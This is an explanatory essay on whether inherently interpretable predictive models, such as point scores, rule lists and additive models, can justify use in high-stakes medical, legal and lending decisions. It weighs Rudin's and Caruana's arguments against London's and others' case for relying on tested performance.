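# Can Inherently Interpretable Models Justify Use in Safety-Critical Decisions?

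## What interpretable models are and what is claimed for them

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose structure lets a person follow how it gets from the facts of a case to a prediction. Such models are older than machine learning. A criminological model from 1928 predicted who would violate parole by assigning points for traits such as being a "recent immigrant", and physicians have since written hundreds of point scores to estimate medical risks. Today algorithms fit models of the same form to data, and many researchers treat their readability as a reason to trust them where a wrong answer can lead to someone losing their life, freedom or income.

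No single definition covers all interpretable models. Rudin (2018), who makes a much-cited case for these models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that there can never be one, because what people find understandable varies with the field. In practice, designers make a model interpretable by constraining its form. They might keep it small, force the predicted risk to rise with age, or prevent the inputs from interacting.

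### From point scores to curves

The simplest kind is the scoring system, a short list of whole-number points to add up. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reproduce one that screens for obstructive sleep apnea:

| Patient characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | +4 |
| Hypertension | +4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | +2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | +2 more |
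| Female | −6 |

A total above 1 counts as a positive screen. A woman of 62 with hypertension and a body mass index of 31 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so her doctor refers her for a diagnostic test. A woman of the same age with neither condition scores −2 and is not referred. Some scoring systems also come with a table that converts each total into a probability. Good whole-number points are hard to choose. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression turns the many small ones into zeros and loses whatever they jointly contributed to the prediction.

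A rule list replaces the arithmetic with if-then statements. Rudin presents one that an algorithm learned from Florida court data to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. Its rules, in order, predict arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or if the person has more than three prior offenses. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The user reads from the top and stops at the first rule that fits. A decision tree is the more general form, in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction.

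Rules of this kind cut a continuous quantity such as age into a few blocks. The generalized additive model (GAM), which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, keeps the adding-up of a scoring system but lets each input contribute along a curve:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $E[y]$ its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability $p$ of a yes. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the starting value. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, the curve that gives one input's contribution at each of its values, so a reader can plot the age curve and see what the model adds at 40 or at 80. The optional last sum holds terms for chosen pairs of inputs, which can be drawn as heat maps. The link function $g$ connects the total to the scale of the outcome. For probabilities it is usually the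 logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, also called the log-odds, which can take any value while $p$ stays between 0 and 1. A scoring system is a special case of a GAM, with a few whole-number steps in place of curves.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used modern GAM, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as open-source Microsoft software in *InterpretML*. It learns its curves by boosting, which means adding up many small corrections. The algorithm grows a shallow decision tree that uses only one input, such as age, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve. It then does the same for the next input, working on the remaining error. After the last input, it returns to the first and repeats the cycle; Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds for the best results. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains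 that all the age trees can be combined into one age curve because each tree uses a single input. The finished model is a set of lookup tables whose entries the computer adds.

The algorithm also shifts each curve so that it averages zero. This matters for reading the curves because different sets of curves could otherwise give the same predictions. For example, one could raise the whole age curve by 0.5 and lower the whole blood pressure curve by 0.5. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies EBMs to earthquake ground movement, gives this reason for centering the curves.

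Interpretable models can be readable in different ways. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each part makes sense separately. The five-line sleep apnea score is both. An EBM with forty curves is only decomposable, and loses that property if its inputs are obscure. Lipton also points out that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

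### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

Many models are opaque. A deep neural network involves more steps than anyone can follow, and some quite simple formulas are opaque because a company keeps them secret. The common remedy is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an explanation of the model's output after the fact. LIME, for instance, takes one prediction, fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behavior on similar inputs, and presents the linear model's coefficients as the reasons. For images, a saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect the output.

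In an inherently interpretable model, such as an additive model, the curves the reader sees give the actual numbers that the computer adds, whereas LIME's coefficients only estimate how a separate, opaque model behaves near a particular input. Rudin argues that such an explanation can never match the opaque model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are.

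A model that closely matches another model's outputs may still use different variables. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that the COMPAS formula may not include race, since age and criminal history, which correlate with race, could produce the same pattern even without a race variable.

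This objection does not apply to every explanation produced after the fact. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) gives the example of a decision tree too large to understand as a whole. An algorithm can compare two neighboring endpoints of the tree and report which small change in the inputs would have altered the outcome. That report is partial, but it is true of the tree because it comes from the tree's structure. The problem arises when the explanation relies on a second model.

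### An invented example

Suppose a hospital has fitted an additive model to estimate the risk that a patient with a lung infection will die. The model, the patient and all the numbers are invented. For one older patient who has worrying blood pressure and also has asthma, the terms are these:

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.0 |
| Age | +1.2 |
| Blood pressure | +0.8 |
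| Asthma | −0.4 |
| Total | −1.4 |

Converting the total from log-odds gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{1.4})$, or about 20%. Without the asthma term, the total would be −1.0 and the probability about 27%.

Anyone on the ward can see that the asthma line lowers this patient's estimated risk by about seven percentage points, and this is certainly what the model computes.

The table cannot show whether asthma really makes the patient less likely to die. The −0.4 reflects a pattern in the hospital's past cases, where patients with asthma died less often than otherwise similar patients. Perhaps asthma somehow protects them. Perhaps doctors treated them sooner and more aggressively, which is how researchers explained the same pattern in a real pneumonia model. Or perhaps staff recorded asthma mainly for patients who were well enough to give a full history. The number would be −0.4 under any of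 these explanations, so choosing between them requires evidence from outside the model, such as treatment records, physiology or a trial. Readers may notice the problem here because the term looks odd, but most would have passed over a +0.4 that the fit produced for equally bad reasons.

If the hospital sends home anyone whose predicted risk is below 25%, it will discharge this patient solely because of the asthma term, and the patient will miss the prompt care that may have kept earlier patients with asthma alive. If the hospital uses the same model only to forecast how many patients will die next month, the term does no harm and probably improves the forecast, as long as treatment stays the same.

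### Readable, correct, safe to use

The example involves three separate claims, which writers on interpretability often run together.

Whether a model is readable depends on the reader as well as the model. Sokol and Vogt stress that "interpretable" always presupposes an observer, usually one with technical training and knowledge of the field. They cite an experiment in which people looked at a drawing of a decision tree and had to name its most important input. Although nothing was hidden from them, people tended to pick the input at the top, which is not necessarily the most important.

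A correct model matches the world both in its outputs (do about 20% of patients like this one die?) and in the relations it has learned (does asthma lower the risk?). The hospital's model could have accurate outputs but have learned false relations. Additive models have a further difficulty here, nonidentifiability, which means that different sets of curves can fit the same data equally well.

Whether a model is safe depends on how it is used and what harm could result. A crude screening score may be acceptable if a positive result leads only to a further test, while even a correct estimate is useless if it arrives after the patient has left. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) takes its definition from engineering, where safety means reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of outcomes severe enough to count as harms. Risk is the expected harm when the probability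 of each outcome is known. Uncertainty arises when those probabilities are unknown, for example because the training data included hardly any patients like the one being treated.

People traditionally associate "safety-critical" with aircraft and nuclear plants. Varshney and Alemzadeh apply safety to self-driving cars and surgical robots, and to decisions about parole, medical treatment and loans, where a mistake quickly harms an identifiable person. They leave out most advertising and spam filtering, whose errors rarely harm people immediately and severely. The debate over interpretable models follows this broad usage, and most of its examples come from hospitals, courts and lenders.

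Engineers in safety-critical industries normally write an assurance case to explain why a system is fit for use. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), by SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. A safety case is an assurance case that concludes the system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims (statements that can be true or false), evidence (such as test results), and arguments that link the two.

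For the invented hospital, the top claim might be that using the model to decide who goes home does not increase deaths. Below it, "Doctors can read every term" could support the claim that doctors will catch a wrong term before it hurts anyone. That inference needs its own evidence, such as a trial in which doctors use a model with a planted error. The further inference that doctors who catch the error will treat the patient differently also needs its own evidence.

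### What advocates claim, and where opinions divide

Varshney and Alemzadeh count interpretable models as a form of "inherently safe design", which means removing a hazard instead of controlling it, as when a builder fills an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. They reason that a person who inspects the model can find quirks of the data and remove them. The comparison is somewhat generous, because the airship builder already knows that hydrogen burns, while the reader of a risk model has to recognize the hazard first. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, base the argument mainly on the mismatch between a model and its post-hoc explanation, since an unusual case can look harmless in the explanation when the model's output for it would do serious damage. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) calls for inherently interpretable models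 in fields from housing valuation to autonomous weapons. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), however, urge researchers in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* to be cautious about calling additive models suitable for safety-critical applications.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models wherever a good one exists, because people can then find errors and argue about them. A rival position holds that performance tested under the conditions of use is what protects people, whether or not anyone can read the model. Its premise is Lipton's observation that interpretability serves no purpose if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well. A third, intermediate position is that readability is necessary in high-stakes settings but never sufficient. Sokol and Vogt argue this about understanding, and the third position extends their argument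 to safety.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If interpretable models predict less accurately, requiring them causes some deaths as well as preventing others. If the curves of an additive model do not mean what they seem to, or if doctors and caseworkers fail to notice a bad term when they look at it, then inspection protects people less than its advocates suppose. And if a simple structure allows someone to prove limits on a model's output, interpretable models may have a safety advantage even if no one reads them.

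## The case for requiring interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for interpretable models by pointing to the failings of opaque ones, beginning with the mismatch between a model and its post-hoc explanation. A judge who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot rely on any particular one. The judge also cannot rely on the model, because the explanation was the only reason given for trusting it.

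Even an accurate explanation can leave out important information. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky, for which the saliency map for the label "husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps therefore show which pixels affect the output but not how the network uses them. Researchers who demonstrate such methods often show only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

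Decision-makers also know things that are not in the database. COMPAS, a score courts use to predict reoffending, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it is left out. With a published scoring system, a judge could see that no line covers the current crime. The judge would still have to decide how much weight to give a brutal assault, but would not assume that it was already included in the score.

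Input errors are another danger. A COMPAS score draws on more than 130 factors, which staff enter in a survey. If they mistype 1% of the entries, only about 27% of surveys ($0.99^{130}$) would be free of mistakes, so nearly three in four defendants would get a score with at least one wrong input. Rudin reports that such errors have sometimes decided bail outcomes. Her objection here is to the model's length and secrecy. An additive model with 130 terms would have the same typing errors, and she notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be interpretable if its owner published it. Defendants could recalculate their own scores if the model were short and public.

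Opaque models are also hard to troubleshoot, and adding an explanation gives their owners a second model to debug. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air quality estimates from a proprietary model by the company BreezoMeter, which rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders cannot find out why the model failed. Rudin attributes such failures partly to incentives, since a company can profit from a secret score and lose nothing when a prisoner serves too long because of it. She also cites a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine. She acknowledges that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed that fault too, so this example supports inspecting models by any available method.

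### A duty to use the interpretable model

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. The burden would fall on the seller, and selling an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists might count as false advertising. A weaker version would let organizations use opaque models but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would at least have to try those methods. Rudin concedes that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. To replace the lost license fees, she suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

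*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial on data analysis, argues that opaque models should not be used for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary", and adds that it is unclear whether they ever are. It explains that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognizing handwriting and placing advertisements, where errors average out, whereas in a high-stakes decision a single false negative may be too many.

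The duty Rudin herself proposes would still allow an opaque model that predicts better than any interpretable one, so it does not ask anyone to accept more deaths for the sake of interpretability. Its effect therefore depends on how often an equally good interpretable model exists. Rudin says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model. She expects this to hold widely because data usually allow many different models of about equal accuracy, some of them simple.

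Her main exhibit is the rule list for predicting arrest within two years, which uses only age, sex and prior offenses. An algorithm called CORELS produced it by solving

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i]\;+\;\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

where $f$ ranges over rule lists, $n$ is the number of past cases and the size is the number of rules. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of a rule. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older methods add rules one at a time and may miss the best combination, so when they do badly nobody can tell whether the method or the simple form is to blame. CORELS finds the best possible list, and on the court data from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute.

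Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. This is good evidence that the court there gained no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy or its 130 factors. It is weaker evidence for using the list, because matching COMPAS in one county does not make either tool accurate enough to decide who goes to jail, and both predict arrests, which are not the same as crimes. However, any defense lawyer can see and challenge the list's weaknesses, such as its prediction of arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even those with no record.

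### The pneumonia models

Advocates most often cite a case in which researchers found a fault by reading a model. In the mid-1990s a large research project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

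The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one of the rules it learned was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers raised this rule with the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and these patients probably sought help sooner because they paid attention to their breathing. Prompt, aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. Using the rule to decide admissions would have withheld that treatment.

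*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its neural networks. The researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they did not know what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore judged the networks too risky for patients and used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

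Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It records 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, from age and blood pressure to chest X-ray findings, and 10.86% of the patients died. They trained an additive model, with a curve for each fact and ten pairwise terms, on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest (an opaque model that combines many decision trees) and the 0.843 of logistic regression.

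The asthma term reappeared and again lowered the predicted risk. The researchers describe two ways to fix this. The term can be deleted, which leaves the average prediction unchanged because the terms are centered on zero, or experts can redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

Reading the remaining terms showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either effect. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had entered normal or unmeasured heart rates as zero for 91% of patients.

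Ordinary testing would have missed the asthma fault. The test patients came from the same hospitals, where doctors had treated asthma patients just as aggressively, so a model that rated them low-risk would have scored well. To find the fault, someone had to look at the model's asthma term, or at least think to check how the model treated asthma. This is the strongest argument for interpretable models, and it applies wherever past decisions have shaped the outcomes in the data.

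The study gives less support to the idea that readers will generally catch such faults. The doctors caught this one because the false term directly contradicted what they already knew, that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. Nobody planted errors of different sizes to see which ones doctors would find. The neural networks never reached patients, and Caruana and colleagues fitted their 2015 model to old records and did not report using it in care. The case therefore shows how a fault can be found before deployment, but it does not show whether patients do better when hospitals use interpretable models.

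Finding the fault also did not reveal the correct risk for asthma patients. Deleting the term treats their risk as average, although the doctors thought it was much higher without hospital care. Redrawing the term requires an estimate of their risk without that care, which the data do not contain, and Caruana (2017) points out that collecting such data would be unethical because it would mean withholding care from people with asthma. Caruana and colleagues also warn against interpreting the curves as causal effects. Adding or removing an input and refitting the model would change other curves too.

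Whether a model needs repair depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for a health insurer but not for doctors deciding on treatment.

### Removing a hazard by design

Varshney and Alemzadeh reach a similar conclusion from safety engineering. A designer can make a system inherently safe, leave a margin for error, arrange for the system to fail safely, or rely on procedures such as audits and training. Varshney and Alemzadeh place interpretable models in the first category. They worry that the training data may contain patterns that will not hold in use. Standard training minimizes the average error on past cases, so it rewards a model for exploiting those patterns. They do not count post-hoc explanation as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions.

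They support this with a project at IBM, where Varshney worked, to predict which employees would resign within six months. The team insisted on a model made of readable rules. Several of the most predictive inputs turned out to reflect the contracts of people who had joined IBM when it bought their company. These employees had agreed to stay for a fixed period, and the pattern would disappear once those periods ended. As with asthma, the readers needed outside knowledge to see the problem, in this case knowledge of IBM's acquisitions.

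Readable rules could not solve one problem in the same project. An employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and the data contained nobody similar. Any prediction for that person would be a guess, however clear the rule, so the team had people review such rare cases by hand. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat failing safely in this way as a separate strategy.

They go further than Rudin in one respect, since Rudin's rule applies only when performance is equal. They accept that interpretability may reduce accuracy on standard tests, and think the loss is worthwhile because interpretability makes the model's behavior on new cases less uncertain. However, Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, limits the argument to applications where safety is important, and considers minimizing average error sufficient elsewhere.

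Some recent research aims to make interpretable models easier to build. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* cites Rudin, along with Mary Cummings, who would keep AI out of life-and-death decisions unless people can test its logic for wrong outputs. The paper describes an algorithm that evolves additive models over many generations, selecting for low prediction error and low complexity. The complexity penalty depends on the number of inputs and the width of the uncertainty bands around the model's curves. On California house prices from the 1990 census, the most accurate model the algorithm found beat a standard additive model in all five runs, with a lower complexity penalty each time.

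The researchers argue that the result is also safer for high-stakes decisions, because the bands widen where data are scarce, which warns the user. They did not test this. House prices are a low-stakes subject, and they did not check whether people understand the simpler models better. In one run the algorithm dropped the age of the house, for which the standard model had fitted a wiggly curve. That makes the model easier to read, but it does not prove that age has no effect on price.

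### A score in hospital use

Interpretable models have also been used in patient care. After a brain injury or during critical illness, people can have seizures with no outward signs, which doctors can detect only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous EEG monitoring is expensive and needs trained readers, so hospitals have to choose whom to monitor and for how long.

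Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, built a scoring system for this purpose from 5,427 recordings at three US hospitals. They used RiskSLIM, a method that Ustun and Rudin describe in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) and that researchers have also used to build a screening questionnaire for adult ADHD. It solves

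$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\Big(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\Big)+\lambda\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[b_j\neq 0],\qquad b_j\in\{-10,\dots,10\}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of factor $j$ for recording $i$, $y_i$ is +1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not, and $b_j$ is the number of points for factor $j$. The first term is the logistic regression loss, and the second adds a penalty for each factor used. The algorithm searches only whole-number values of $b_j$, so the points don't need rounding afterwards.

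The resulting score, 2HELPS2B, is named with a mnemonic for its six factors. A patient gets two points for brief rhythmic discharges on the EEG and one point each for an earlier seizure and four other EEG patterns. Ordinary logistic regression with the same size limits had an average calibration error (the gap between predicted and observed risk) of 8.9%, compared with 2.7% for 2HELPS2B. An unrestricted regression with 21 factors did slightly better than 2HELPS2B, with an AUC of 0.837 against 0.819 and a calibration error of 2.0%, but doctors could not have calculated it by hand.

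*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) then tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals, five in the United States and one in Brussels. The AUC was 0.804, and the calibration error was 4.0%, within the 5% limit the researchers had set for reliable clinical use.

| Total points | Predicted risk of seizure | Observed, 2017 data | Observed, 2020 data |
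|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The predictions are close except at a score of two, where the predicted risk was seven percentage points too low in both datasets. Anyone can calculate the score, but finding this error took thousands of recordings.

In the 2020 study, the researchers also used the score to recommend how long to monitor patients. They advised no further monitoring for patients who score 0 in the first hour of EEG, 12 hours for a score of 1, and at least 24 hours for a score of 2 or more. They estimate that doctors following this advice would miss a later seizure in 3% to 4% of patients in each group. Several of the score's developers also ran this study, and nearly half of the patients came from Massachusetts General Hospital, where one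 of them worked. The researchers left the effect on costs and patients' health to later work.

The largest reported benefits come from a Duke University news story, Kingery's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*. Kingery reports that after the University of Wisconsin and Massachusetts General Hospital had used the scorecard for a year, monitoring time per patient had fallen by 63.6%, which saved $6.1 million and allowed the hospitals to monitor nearly three times as many patients. The story names no study behind these figures. One of the developers says in it that the score is saving lives, but the story doesn't give a count.

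Doctors in Texas who had not developed the score found a smaller effect. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how they added it to EEG reports at three hospital campuses and compared the next four months with the two months before. Among patients with a score of 2 or less, average monitoring time fell by 22.5%, short of their 30% target. They report that none of these patients had a seizure, but they had excluded everyone who had one during monitoring. More usefully, all 18 patients they excluded for that reason after the change had scored above 2 in the first hour. The study was small and could not show whether patients' health improved.

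Valaparla and colleagues also counted a score of 2 as low risk, whereas the 2020 study had counted it as high risk. The score was simple enough to calculate correctly, but hospitals still disagreed about what a result meant. Doctors also did not always follow the advice to monitor patients who scored 0 for one hour. After the change, these patients stayed on the EEG for an average of 16.4 hours. Valaparla and colleagues suggest that doctors tend to monitor for longer when a patient is heavily sedated or has had large doses of anti-seizure drugs, neither of which the score takes into account.

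## The case for trusting tested performance instead

Researchers found the error in the 2HELPS2B score by testing it rather than reading it. Some philosophers and physicians think that measured results are generally what protect patients, and that a model that passes the right tests does not also need to be readable. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism. Its rationale is that medicine should judge models by the same standards of evidence as its other interventions.

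### Medicine without mechanisms

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published the best-known defense of this position in 2019. He begins with why people want experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs a thicker beam, because engineers understand loads and materials well enough to calculate what will happen. The explanation lets other people check the decision and hold the engineer to account. People expect the same of doctors, and so of software that advises doctors.

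London answers that medicine often lacks knowledge of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although why it helps is still uncertain. Evidence that these treatments work justifies their use.

Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In a trial of beta-carotene for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took it developed more lung cancer and died more often than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although developers had some reason to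 expect each one to work.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, a careful test is better evidence than a convincing reason. This argument does not apply to bridges, whose causes of failure are well understood, but it probably applies to predicting crime or loan defaults, where causes are at least as poorly understood as in medicine.

The argument also applies to doctors' own judgment. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient with several illnesses relies on learned associations that nobody else can inspect. People can at least measure the accuracy of software and improve it step by step.

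If accuracy is what helps patients, giving some of it up will harm some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program screens 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have cancer, and that an opaque model detects 900 of the cancers while an interpretable one detects 870. Anyone who chooses the interpretable model accepts 30 more missed cancers and has to show that its interpretability prevents at least as much harm in some other way. London calls it a "lethal prejudice" to have a blanket preference for simpler models without concrete assurance of such benefits.

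London wants regulators to limit each model to the specific tasks it has passed tests for, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions, rather than take a developer's accuracy figures on trust. Developers should test the model on several datasets from different settings and look for the point at which its accuracy breaks down. Before hospitals adopt it, a prospective trial, which follows patients from the time the model comes into use, should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Audits should continue afterwards. *OASIS +*, which presents a model that predicts deaths in hospital from ten clinical measurements, describes how such a trial could work. Researchers would make the model's results available for a randomly chosen group of patients, and hospitals should adopt the model if those patients do better.

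London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia case than Caruana does. All the patients' outcomes, not only those of patients with asthma, reflect the treatment they received, so correcting the asthma term leaves the same problem in the other terms. In London's view, such data shouldn't be used to decide who needs care, and a readable model can encourage this mistake because a plausible term looks like a fact about the disease. This is a good reason to doubt that editing terms repairs a model, but a weaker reason to stop reading them, since the odd asthma term led the pneumonia researchers to ask what their data could support.

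### Readability as a means to other goals

Grote lists the philosopher Maya Krishnan among writers who take an instrumental view of opacity, meaning they consider it a problem only when it interferes with some purpose. On this view, anyone who demands a readable model has to say what purpose it serves, and there is often a more direct way to achieve that purpose. A hospital that wants equal accuracy for different ethnic groups can measure error rates by group, and one that wants a model to work on its own patients can test it on them. Readability is at best a proxy for these goals, and a poor one if the hospital can measure them directly.

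This reasoning works best when people know what to measure. Testing error rates by group, for example, requires someone to think of the group first. The pneumonia researchers worried about this problem with their neural networks.

McCoy and colleagues make a similar case for health care. As summarized by Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, they argue that the main aim is to have interventions that work, and that medicine already uses some that nobody fully understands, so explanations are secondary once good evidence shows that a tool is effective.

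Evidence-based medicine requires doctors to appraise evidence critically, and *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* argues that they can do this for an opaque model without an explanation of its output. They can examine how developers built and tested the model, as they would with a treatment trial, and compare a patient's age or ethnicity with the training data. Developers have to publish those details, so a secret score such as COMPAS would not meet this requirement either.

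Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a narrower argument in 2021. According to Cinà and colleagues, they accept that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but not that explanations help with a particular patient. Users often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single prediction makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. For example, a heat map may highlight the part of a scan that shows a kidney. The doctor recognizes the kidney but cannot know whether the model responded to it or to something else in the same area.

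Ghassemi, a computer scientist, raised a related worry in a 2020 talk. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi thinks people trust a machine too much when they believe it can do something they cannot, or when they expect it to reduce a risk. Both conditions are common in intensive care, and an explanation may increase that excess trust. Ghassemi would prefer doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because it was trained on data from a different population, and would reserve explanations mainly for auditors looking for flaws and bias.

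### Verification in place of explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents the current form of the view. This position paper, by nearly fifty authors, including Ghassemi, from universities and technology companies, proposes that verification should replace explanation. In verification, qualified experts in a field systematically test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without having to explain how the system works inside.

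Afroogh and colleagues separate the practical question of whether a recommendation is reliable enough to act on from the scientific question of how the model produces it. They argue that experts can answer the first by testing while research on the second continues. Their example is acetaminophen, a painkiller people have used safely for decades although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Patients rely on doctors and pharmacists instead of evaluating the pharmacology themselves, and Afroogh and colleagues want people to rely on AI outputs through experts in the same way.

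Each field would have standard tests, expert panels with their own criteria, and certificates that record how a system performed under controlled conditions. Auditors would keep checking the system's accuracy in different settings, and outside experts could challenge its outputs.

Sometimes an expert can verify a single output before acting on it, as when a radiologist looks at the spot where a model has marked a tumor. Nobody can check a 20% risk of death that way, because the patient will either die or survive. Verifying a risk model has to mean testing it on many patients, which brings the proposal close to London's.

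Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that experts bring the biases of their disciplines, and that waiting for expert panels could slow deployment and powerful interests could capture them. Most of the evidence they cite is about how explanations fail. In one study, for example, explanations did not help 457 clinicians recognize that an AI system was biased. Such findings weaken the case for explanations, but they do not show that expert panels would catch the errors.

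### Which arguments apply to interpretable models

Afroogh and colleagues explicitly exclude inherently interpretable models from their critique, and say that people could prefer such models where they perform adequately. Their central argument builds a dilemma from Rudin's point that an explanation that perfectly matches an opaque model could replace it. If the match is imperfect, users need another model to explain the gap. An additive model has no separate explanatory model, so the dilemma does not arise. This also helps explain why Varshney, who classed interpretable models as inherently safe design, co-wrote the paper.

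Several other well-known criticisms concern only post-hoc explanation. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Babic and colleagues use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that such explanations leave. Grote counts Babic and colleagues among the supporters of models that are interpretable by design. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a study that found saliency maps too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions. This work supports Rudin's argument, although people sometimes cite it against interpretability in general.

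The argument of Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam applies only in part. Cinà and colleagues point out that it mostly concerns images, where a single pixel means nothing. Health records contain named quantities, so a doctor can consider whether a patient's body mass index and glucose are sensible reasons for a prediction. With an additive model, the doctor also knows that the model actually used these terms to compute the prediction. But if glucose added 0.6 to the log-odds, the doctor still cannot tell from the model whether 0.6 is right for this patient.

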